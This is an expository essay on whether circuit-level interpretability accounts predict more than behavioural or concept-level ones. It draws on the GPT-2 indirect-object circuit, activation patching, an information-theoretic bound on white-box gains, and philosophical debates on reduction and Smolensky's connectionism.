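# Levels of description for neural networks: what circuit-level accounts can and cannot predict

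## At what levels can a neural network be described?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the function gives useful outputs. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules that the trained network ends up following, so someone has to study the finished network to find those rules. Researchers can describe the network at several levels. A behaviour-level account records which outputs the network gives for which inputs, without describing its internals. A concept-level account describes what the network represents internally, such as a topic or a person's name. A circuit-level account describes which internal components compute an output, what each one does and how they connect.

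Each of these is a level of description, a choice of what to count as the parts and properties of the system. Testing outputs is fast. Tracing components, which is called mechanistic interpretability, takes far more computing power and researcher time, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out. Researchers do it partly because they hope to make claims that hold beyond the inputs they have already tried. It is an open question, and mostly an empirical one, whether knowing the components allows predictions that outputs and concepts don't, and whether any such predictions are general enough to count as laws.

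### Inside a transformer

A language model such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The model computes these scores using its weights, which are parameters set during training that stay the same for every input. The intermediate results it computes for a particular input are called activations.

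GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture that also underlies ChatGPT and Claude. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through 12 layers. Each layer runs 12 attention heads and then a block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The heads move information between positions, while the MLP works on each position by itself. Neither overwrites the stream; both add to it:

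*stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP*

The final stream is the token's starting representation plus everything that the components in every layer have added, although a rescaling step complicates the sum slightly. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed to the logit of a single word.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the key's position, or the more it "attends" to it. The head also takes a value from each position, which carries the information to be moved, and adds the weighted sum of these values to the current position.

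Many neurons, meaning single activations, respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features rather than assigning one concept to each neuron. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. In practice, this is often a direction, or a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Its nodes can be heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the paths information takes between them.

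### One sentence described three ways

The most studied circuit in any language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

The behaviour-level account is a one-line rule to output whichever of the two names doesn't appear twice. This rule summarises the behaviour well but imperfectly. Wang and colleagues checked it on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The correct name outscored the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 (a gap that makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other). But the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink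 to". In its own run of the task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7%.

At the concept level, the network represents which name is repeated through two signals, one for the name's identity ("John") and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by feeding in activations in which one signal was intact and the other inverted, and found that position had the larger effect. The model's behavior is therefore mostly closer to "avoid the name in that position" than to "avoid John". A concept-level account does not need to specify which parts of the network detect the repetition or which parts act on it.

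The circuit-level account supplies those parts. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write down its position |
| Induction Heads | At the second "John", find the token after the first one, using what the Previous Token Heads left there, and so also signal the repetition |
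| S-Inhibition Heads | At the last token, pick up the repetition signal and turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Copy the name if someone disables the Name Mover Heads |

According to Wang and colleagues, the heads together carry out a three-step algorithm that finds all the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs what is left. Some heads have clearly specialised roles. When the researchers simulated a Name Mover Head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit leaves out the MLPs. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling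 all of those later MLPs at once left the model unable to do the task.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

The evidence for such a diagram comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. The basic technique is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a standard recipe. The example below applies it to a pair of prompts from *Attribution Patching*, a post on Neel Nanda's website, using round numbers made up for illustration.

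1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" at the end, with the answer "John".
2. Choose a measure, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Say it is +3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
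4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the output of one attention head at the last token with the saved clean output. Let everything after that head recompute.
5. Read off the measure. If it is still −3.5, this head alone doesn't restore the clean answer. If it has risen to −1.5, the patch has recovered 2 of the 7 points between the two runs, or 29%.
6. Repeat for every head.

If the measure rises to 0, it has covered half the distance, but the patch may have removed the evidence for "John" without adding any for "Mary", as *how to think about activation patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns. The choice of prompts also limits what patching can reveal. Both prompts contain the same names in the same opening order and both call for a name at the end, so a head that only detects that a name comes next behaves identically in the two runs, and patching does not reveal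 it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing all the names in order to find every relevant head.

The direction of patching also matters, because pasting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the answer, while pasting corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary to keep it. These can be different components. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting only one changes nothing, so both look dispensable. Both look useless in the opposite test if the job takes both heads, because restoring only one doesn't restore the answer.

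Ablation is cruder than patching because it removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a chosen alternative. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received during training. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name belongs there, but not which name.

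They traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of activation patching in which a change to one head reaches only a chosen target. Patching the direct path to the logits sharply reduced the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head number), which were identified as the Name Movers. It increased the difference for heads 10.7 and 11.10, so those heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They then patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries and found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-Inhibition Heads, shape those queries. Another round of patching led to the heads that detect the duplicate.

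To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit. The average logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. For completeness, a harder test, they knocked the same heads out of both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still matched. They did for random sets of heads, but for sets the researchers had searched for to make the two diverge, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. The researchers discovered the Backup Name Movers when they disabled all three Name Mover Heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads took over.

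### What later work has revised

The 87% figure has held up worst. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test by ablating connections instead of whole heads, patching in single examples instead of averages, or ablating at all token positions instead of selected ones. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores also varied widely between sentences under any one method. This seems the more serious problem for prediction, because a circuit that matches the model on average but misses on many individual prompts is a weak guide to what the model will do on the next one.

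Later work also revised the roles assigned to some heads. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the Negative Name Movers hedge the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined head 10.7 across the whole training distribution and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head makes that word less likely. This accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It also explains 39% of the puzzling recovery after ablation in a narrow task, because once the copying heads are removed there is nothing left to suppress. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and concluded that part of it is a generic procedure for copying from a list of options. The "indirect object identification circuit" is named after the task in which researchers first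 studied it, but its parts do more than that task.

Other results support the original picture. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) redrew the circuit with features as its nodes and recovered much the same stages, though the S-Inhibition group overlapped only partly, with heads 7.3 and 8.10 on both lists. Most circuit work also assumes that an effect measured by patching one head stays the same when another head changes. Patching heads singly can't check this in general, so Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), changed an S-Inhibition Head and measured the effect of a Name Mover Head with its output held fixed. In the median run, the effect shifted by 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for this one connection, but they call the result exploratory because their comparison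 with control heads was inconclusive.

### Marr's levels, and where a circuit belongs

Cognitive scientists debated levels of description well before interpretability researchers did, and interpretability papers regularly borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme. It has three levels, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimal numerals, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementational level, a mechanical or electronic device performs those steps.

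It is tempting to pair these three with behaviour, concept and circuit, but the pairing doesn't hold up.

The behavioural level differs from Marr's computational level, although *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, equates the two. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the computational level as concerning the abstract problem that a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. For the sentence about the drink, the ideal solution is "Mary" every time, but a behaviour-level account of GPT-2 small has to include the occasions when the model assigns a higher probability to "John". Two systems with the same goal can make different mistakes, and those mistakes matter a good deal for prediction.

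Concepts and circuits can belong to the same level of description. Marr's middle level covers both representations and the algorithm that operates on them. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) therefore place both the study of what a network represents and the study of its circuits at this level. They add that analysts can find different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on their method.

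Others place circuits lower down. He and colleagues speak of circuit studies "at the implementation level". Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, treat neurons, circuits and modules as coarser or finer ways of describing the implementation. They caution that finding a part with a causal effect doesn't yet explain what the part does, and that in brains circuits rarely correspond one to one with steps of an algorithm. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also locates the strength of mechanistic work in the implementation, while allowing that it can in principle reach the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, disagree outright. For them the implementation of a neural network is matrix multiplication on computer chips,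 about which there is almost nothing left to learn, so whatever interpretability discovers must sit higher up. The definition in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points the same way: the field translates a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. (The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky drew a different line again, between a conceptual level of symbols and a subconceptual level of many small numerical activities.)

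Much of this disagreement is about terminology. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio's earlier version of the scheme, had four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". That level describes the 2022 circuit rather well. But the circuit-level account of GPT-2 small combines two claims that support different predictions. The first, "remove the repeated name and output the other", is an algorithm. It supports predictions about sentences nobody has tried, and another network could run it on other parts. The second, that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do the copying, supports predictions about what happens when someone disables those heads, in this network only. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found the same basic steps in GPT-2 Medium, but the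 one active negative head there is 19.1, in a layer that GPT-2 small doesn't have.

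## When can a lower-level account predict more?

A complete record of a network's behaviour would predict every one of its outputs. With a table of every possible input to GPT-2 small and its output, for example, someone could look up any answer without knowing about attention heads. A complete list of the weights would predict the outputs equally well, because anyone who has it can run the model on each input and fill in the table. But nobody could work back from the table to the weights, because swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs.

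Neither the table of outputs nor the list of weights is much use as an account. The table would need a row for every prompt, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. The weights fit on a laptop, but predicting from them means running the model, so the prediction is just the model's output. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner similarly argue that writing a language model out as one giant mathematical function would not explain what it does in any specific context.

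A lower-level account predicts more than a higher-level one if it does better on cases that nobody used to build either. The relevant comparison is between short accounts that people build from limited evidence, such as a rule that summarises a few thousand outputs and a circuit diagram drawn from a few hundred patching runs.

### Two programs that add

Suppose someone tests two addition programs on all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and both get every sum right. One program stores the 10,000 answers in a table and looks them up by the last two digits of each number. The other adds column by column and carries.

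Given 347 + 285, the carrying program adds each column, carries as needed, and outputs 632. The table program uses only the last two digits of each number, so it looks up 47 + 85 and outputs 132. The test results fit both programs equally well, so no one could have predicted this difference from them alone. Someone who had read the code could have predicted both answers.

This is the basic argument for a lower-level account, but it's easy to overstate. A tester who tries a single three-digit sum learns the same thing without reading any code, so reading the code only helps with tests that the tester can't run or hasn't thought of. The description of the code also has to be detailed enough. Knowing that the program uses a table isn't enough to predict what it does with 347 + 285, since it could just as well return an error. The prediction depends on knowing that the program ignores extra digits,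 which a researcher who had only studied the code running on two-digit sums could easily miss.

Real networks could plausibly use a stored table. Millière and Buckner treat memorisation as the null hypothesis for any impressive result, because deep networks can learn the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to find, though they also argue that memorisation can't account for everything language models do. But behavioural tests can be much more discriminating than a benchmark score. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend tests that map unexpected behaviour in edge cases, look for patterns of breakdown and check for behavioural signatures of a specific algorithm. A tester following this advice would have tried three-digit numbers first.

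### Four things to predict

"Predicting what a network will do" covers at least four different targets, and a behaviour-level account stands differently towards each of them.

| Target | Example | What a behaviour-level account offers |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | Which name GPT-2 small will prefer in a new kind of sentence | An extension of the rule that fits the old sentences |
| Interventions on internals | What happens to the output if someone disables head 9.9 | Nothing, by definition |
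| Effects of further training | What the model will do after training on new text | A guess from how earlier training runs changed outputs |
| Other networks | Whether GPT-2 Medium will do the same | A guess from how similarly trained networks behave |

A behaviour-level account makes no predictions about interventions on a network's internals, so a circuit-level account automatically predicts more there, which proves little by itself. Researchers also find circuits by intervening, so the prediction that disabling a Name Mover Head will change the score of "Mary" partly repeats the measurement that led them to include the head in the circuit.

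Predicting the effects of new interventions is a fairer test of a circuit-level account, and those predictions can be wrong. For example, a diagram of the name-finding circuit that left out the backup heads would wrongly predict that disabling the Name Mover Heads makes performance collapse.

Knowing the code of the adding programs lets us predict what an edit would do. Changing one entry in the big table makes one of the 10,000 sums wrong. If the carrying program keeps a small table of digit sums, changing its entry for 7 + 5 from 12 to 13 makes 199 sums wrong, which are all those with a 7 above a 5 in either column. No amount of testing the intact programs would reveal these two numbers. They are useful to someone who plans to edit the program. For everyone else, they are mainly evidence that the description of the code is correct, which is worth having if the description also predicts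 something else.

A lower-level account has a less clear advantage in predicting the effects of further training. Training adjusts weights, so two networks with identical outputs today can behave differently after identical training, and a description of their present behaviour isn't enough to predict the result. But a researcher can watch many training runs and record which patterns of output tend to follow which, without describing the internals. The same applies to comparisons between networks. For these two targets, and for unseen inputs, output-based prediction is a serious alternative to an account of the internals.

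### How much can internal evidence add?

For unseen inputs there is a mathematical limit on the advantage. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, proved it for a model that answers yes or no. It uses five quantities:

- D is the black-box evidence, meaning the questions an investigator has put to the model and the answers that came back.
- V is any explanation that the model has given of its own answers.
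- W is the white-box signal, meaning whatever an interpretability method reports about the internals.
- X is a new input.
- Y is the model's answer to X.

Write A(D, V) for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from D, V and X, and A(D, V, W) for the highest accuracy with W as well. Then:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information, I(Y; W | D, V, X), measures how much learning W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers gives 0.69 nats of information.

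Suppose the white-box signal W carries 0.02 nats of information beyond what the investigator already has. Half of that is 0.01, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the signal can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. With 0.005 nats the maximum gain is 5 points, and with no additional information it is zero.

The proof starts from the fact that, with only two possible answers, the best strategy is to guess the more probable one. This gives an accuracy of ½ plus the average distance between the probability of "yes" and ½. Learning W shifts that probability, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the shift. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the shift in each case to the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over cases gives the bound.

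How close a signal gets to the ceiling depends on how confident the investigator already is from the black-box evidence. Suppose that evidence leaves the answer at 50–50, and the white-box signal shifts it to 60–40, favoring "yes" and "no" equally often. The signal carries 0.02 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, which is almost exactly the maximum gain. Now suppose the black-box evidence already puts "yes" at 90%, and the signal moves this to 95% or 85%. The signal carries about 0.014 nats, which would permit a gain of 8.5 points, but accuracy doesn't change because the best guess is still "yes" every time.

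How much an investigator gains by looking inside a model therefore depends on how much they could have learned by questioning it. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the mistake of crediting an interpretability tool with a prediction that questioning the model would also have produced. To measure the tools' gain while controlling for this, they fine-tuned 720 models with known hidden rules. If the behavioral data D is the complete input-output table, the mutual information is zero and internal evidence cannot help.

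The bound is limited in practice because it compares ideal predictors, who extract everything their evidence implies, and real investigators don't manage that. A tool that adds no information in the formal sense could still point a person to a pattern they had missed in the transcript. So a measured gain can exceed the ceiling for ideal predictors, and an account may be useful because it makes the available information easier to use. Philosophers have defended higher-level descriptions on much the same grounds.

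### The case for higher levels

The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why a peg goes through one hole and not another. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) discusses a version in which the peg is a wooden cube 15/16 of an inch on a side, and the board has a square hole 1 inch on a side and a round hole 1 inch across. The peg passes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Working this out takes a few seconds, and the same reasoning applies to a steel peg. A description of every particle in the wood would support the same prediction for this peg, but it would take an enormous amount of work and would have to be redone for the steel one.

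Putnam granted that someone might deduce the peg's behaviour from its particles, but he claimed that the deduction wouldn't explain it, because the relevant facts would be buried among irrelevant ones. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, adds that the laws of particle physics don't predict anything about the peg without the arrangement of the particles, just as the pressure of a gas depends on its container. Similarly, even a perfect circuit diagram of a language model can't predict what the model will write next week without facts about what people will type.

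Sober holds that the particles do explain whether the peg fits. The peg's colour is irrelevant to the fit, but its particles are causally relevant, and an explanation that someone finds tedious is still an explanation. Sober's better example is smoking. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, "smoking causes cancer" is the more general statement, but identifying the carcinogens still matters. It also helps with prediction, since only someone who knows the ingredients could say what would happen if a manufacturer removed one.

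The best-known version of the argument for higher levels is in Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). His example is Gresham's law in economics, which holds that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Things with very different physical make-ups can thus share a higher-level property, which is called multiple realisability. A physical description that covered every payment would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or", and would have to include forms of money that don't exist yet. Someone who thinks in terms of money can make predictions about those forms. Fodor expected psychology to work the same way, since a computer might one day fit a psychological description without having any neurons. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium are a modest example of multiple realisability,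 because they carry out the same name-finding steps with different heads.

Fodor thought the lower level explains why laws outside basic physics have exceptions. If state S₁ usually leads to state S₂, that is because most physical forms of S₁ lead to some physical form of S₂. An exception occurs when S₁ takes a form that doesn't. Nobody can identify that form from the higher-level description, which is the same for every case of S₁.

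GPT-2 small sometimes breaks the rule "prefer the name that isn't repeated", and we can't use the rule to predict which sentences will be exceptions. We might be able to predict them from knowledge of the attention heads. Predicting where a good higher-level rule fails looks like the best opportunity for a circuit-level account to predict more on unseen inputs.

### Trading accuracy for ease

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) asked when a pattern is really in the data and when it is only in the observer's mind. His example is a set of frames of 900 dots, each showing five black bars with some random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots" is shorter if there aren't too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list,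 so a real pattern can have many exceptions.

Two people can use different patterns in the same data and both do well. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with few errors. Suppose, for illustration, that Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, and each bets a dollar at even odds. Jones makes an average of 50 cents per bet and Brown 90 cents. If Brown's method is so laborious that Jones can place twice as many bets, Jones earns more.

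The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, shows the same trade-off more clearly. One rule, based on how many of a cell's eight neighbours are on, determines every future state exactly. But some groups of cells, called "gliders", travel across the grid, and others, called "eaters", consume gliders in four steps. Predictions about gliders and eaters are quick and usually right, unless stray debris gets in the way. Smolensky's view of cognition is similar, with exact laws only at the lower level. A chess computer could in principle be built out of gliders, eaters and other such patterns. Someone who recognises it as a chess computer can predict its next configuration by working out a good chess move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. That prediction may be wrong if the program plays badly or debris breaks the computer.

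On this view, a circuit is more like a glider in the Game of Life than like a cell. The name-finding diagram and the one-line rule about names are both approximations, each with its own error rate. The diagram's lower level doesn't guarantee that it will have fewer errors, or that any reduction in errors will be worth the effort.

### When does evidence carry over?

Fodor's argument assumes that a law about money can hold across all its physical forms. Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), attacked that assumption with the example of jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of green samples seem to support the law "jade is green", but every sample turns out to be jadeite. The apparent law is then really two claims, one about each mineral, and the samples give no support to the claim about nephrite.

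A kind is projectible if finding that some of its members have a property gives a reason to expect the next one to have it. Kim argues that jade isn't projectible because its two forms aren't relevantly similar. A kind can be divided in two and still be projectible, since African and non-African emeralds are alike in the relevant ways. Kim applies the same argument to pain, saying that even if sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that gives no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work in a completely different way.

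The adding programs illustrate this worry. "Programs that add two-digit numbers correctly" is a kind like jade, and what a tester learns from a program that carries digits doesn't transfer to one that looks up answers in a stored table. If neural networks are like that, someone has to look inside them before projecting a behavioural regularity from one network to another, or from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones.

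But different realisers don't always behave differently, and McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* rejects the conclusion that multiply realised kinds are unfit for science. Dennett suggests they might be fit because some regularities survive through selection, such as the principles of aerodynamics that birds' wings respect without containing any statement of them. Training is a selection process of sorts, pushing networks with different internals towards similar outputs on the kind of text they train on. That is a good reason to project from one network to another on similar text, but not on very different text, since the networks may be like the two adding programs, which agreed only on the inputs the tester had checked.

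Kim's objection also applies to circuits. Two heads in different models may both count as "Name Movers" because they copy names on the same few templates, but they may behave differently on other inputs. A shared label is therefore not enough reason to expect that findings about one component will hold for another.

### Explaining and predicting

Much of the philosophical writing that interpretability researchers draw on is about explanation, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and an investigator can work out exactly why a bridge collapsed but still be unable to predict which one will collapse next.

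Interventionism, an influential theory that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward, holds that X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. On this view, explaining an output means finding what would have changed it. Activation patching applies this idea almost literally. But interventionism gives lower levels no inherent priority. Replacing "John" with "Tom" in a prompt is also an intervention, and a behaviour-level account can predict its result.

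Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* sets out the view of the "new mechanists", for whom explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts responsible, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. The first main step, decomposition, splits the task into smaller operations, such as finding the repeated name and copying the other one. The second, localisation, assigns each operation to a component, such as attention head 9.9. Millière and Buckner contrast mechanistic explanation with covering-law explanation, which explains an event by showing that it follows from a general regularity. In their view, mechanisms reveal opportunities for control that a regularity doesn't.

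Knowing a network's mechanism helps predict the effects of interventions, but a mechanism found on one set of inputs may not operate on another. Williams and colleagues deny that any one level is the properly mechanistic one, since a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and the result of another, involving ion channels. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of a mechanistic explanation, so any such explanation must make testable predictions.

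### What would count as a law?

Fodor admitted that he had no independent definition of a law. He characterised a science's natural kinds as whatever its laws mention, and conceded that people who disagree about the kinds will disagree about the laws for the same reasons. But the arguments above yield two workable criteria. A law-like regularity must be projectible, meaning that examined cases are evidence about unexamined ones. It must also support counterfactuals, meaning that we can use it to infer what would happen if conditions were different. Kim's example of a generalisation that falls short is "All the coins in my pockets are copper". It may be true, but we can confirm it only by checking every coin, and its truth is no reason to expect the next coin added to be copper.

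A regularity can have exceptions. If it couldn't, economics and psychology would have no laws. But people can excuse any failed prediction by saying that the regularity only "usually" holds, so it matters whether they can say in advance where the exceptions fall, or at least roughly how common they are.

The claim "Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to" meets the two criteria fairly well within GPT-2 small. It applies to sentences nobody has tried, and it implies what would happen if someone changed the name or disabled the head. It doesn't apply to other networks, because it names one part of one model. A law about circuits would have to describe heads by what they do, and specify which networks will develop them and under what training. Neither criterion requires a law to mention internals, though, so a regularity linking training data to outputs could meet both.

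## What did the symbolic and subsymbolic camps say about prediction?

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists argued about levels of description for the human mind. The established approach modelled thinking as a computer program in which rules operate on symbols such as words and logical formulas. Connectionists modelled it with networks of simple units, each holding a number and joined to others by weighted connections. Today's language models developed from these networks. Both sides agreed that symbols describe much of what minds do, but they disagreed about whether such a description could be exact and, if not, what a more detailed one would add.

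Smolensky (1988) gave a detailed connectionist answer in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it with many short commentaries and his reply.

### Which descriptions are exact?

Smolensky distinguished three levels. At the symbolic level, which he called "conceptual", the parts are symbols for concepts that people consciously use, such as "coffee" or "went". At the subsymbolic level, which he called "subconceptual", the parts are the activities of single units, and numerical equations describe how those activities change. A concept at this level is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The neural level lies below both. He didn't regard his networks as models of neurons, partly because their units have no position in space and send only one kind of signal.

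He then imagined a brain, a connectionist network and a conventional computer running a symbolic program, all doing the same task. The table gives his ratings of how well each level describes each system, with dashes where he gave none.

| Level of description | Brain | Connectionist network | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, for conscious rule-following | – | Good approximation | Exact |
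| Symbolic, for intuition | – | Rough approximation | Exact |
| Subsymbolic | Good approximation | Exact | – |
| Neural | Exact | – | – |

He treated the "good approximation" for the brain as a goal for future research and allowed that the fit might be only rough. He linked the brain to symbols only through the network, so a symbolic account of human intuition would approximate a network account that was itself an approximation of the brain.

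These ratings imply that we can predict high-level behaviour, such as the answer someone will give to a question, while ignoring every level below the highest one that has an exact description. The symbolic program has an exact description at the top level, so knowing about its transistors doesn't improve the prediction. Predicting the network's behaviour exactly requires knowing about its units, but not what they are made of. If the symbolic level were exact for minds too, the connectionists' lower level would be irrelevant to predicting what people do.

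Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, reported why connectionists expected trained networks to differ from computers, then argued against their conclusion. Engineers design a computer's circuits to carry out a fixed set of instructions, so a description in terms of instructions leaves out nothing about the computation. Training does not require a network to have an exact symbolic description, though nothing rules one out.

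The principle covers only what is possible in theory. It doesn't address how much accuracy we lose by using symbols anyway, or how much work we save. Robert Van Gulick objected in a commentary that the level with the exact description may not be the one with the most useful generalisations, since the laws of gases are less exact than the mechanics of their molecules but often more informative. Smolensky replied that both questions matter. He also stressed that his claim was about which exact descriptions are tractable. An exact symbolic account of a network might exist but be too unwieldy to use for prediction.

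### Following a rule and knowing the answer

The two symbolic rows in the table differ because Smolensky thought people have two ways of using knowledge. A beginner in physics follows instructions one step at a time. An expert often sees the answer without consciously applying any rule, much as a native speaker produces a sentence. Smolensky rejected the assumption, built into most symbolic models, that the expert is following similar rules unconsciously.

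In his proposal, one network does both jobs. It stores a verbal rule as a pattern of activity, retrieves it when the situation matches, and holds it steady while carrying it out. A symbolic description fits this well because the rules come one at a time and stay stable. With practice, the network develops connections that lead straight from the problem to the answer, before any rule has time to appear. A list of separate rules describes these connections poorly, because they satisfy many constraints at once and each connection's effect depends on all the others.

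John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, challenged this in his commentary using the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds by adjusting some 20,000 weights. Suppose we tell an English speaker that in the standard spelling of Chinese names, Q sounds like "ch" and X like "sh". The speaker can immediately read such names aloud, which can't come from instantly adjusting thousands of connections.

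Smolensky answered that the new rules enter the system for verbal instructions, while the practised reading process stays as it was. The practised process fails to settle quickly on a pronunciation for an unfamiliar spelling, and this gives the slower verbal rule time to act. He drew several predictions from this account:

- Readers will at first be aware of using the rules.
- Other conscious tasks will interfere with their reading of these names.
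- The names will take a measurably different time to pronounce.
- Readers will make more mistakes if the new rules apply to letters that English pronounces in many settings, for example if T now sounds like D and K like G.

These are good predictions because they are specific and could easily turn out wrong. A symbolic account with only the rule "Q sounds like 'ch'" would not yield them. But Smolensky reported no experiment, and he said it was unknown whether anyone could build a network that learned a verbal rule in one trial.

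McCarthy's other objection concerned a network that Smolensky and colleagues had built from people's descriptions of rooms, using 40 features such as whether a room has a window. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network inferred that it also had a coffee cup but no fireplace. McCarthy pointed out that the network could never learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, because its inputs describe one room at a time. Smolensky did not answer the objection for this network. He conceded that connectionist models of the time usually had to be scrapped when the task grew even slightly, but he thought a network could handle the pantry if its training patterns described whole arrangements of rooms.

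### Where does the approximation break down?

Smolensky compared symbolic and subsymbolic accounts to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball very well, even though physicists no longer accept its basic assumptions. Quantum mechanics explains why it works for large, slow objects and where it stops working. Smolensky wanted subsymbolic theory to explain, in the same way, when and why symbolic accounts are accurate.

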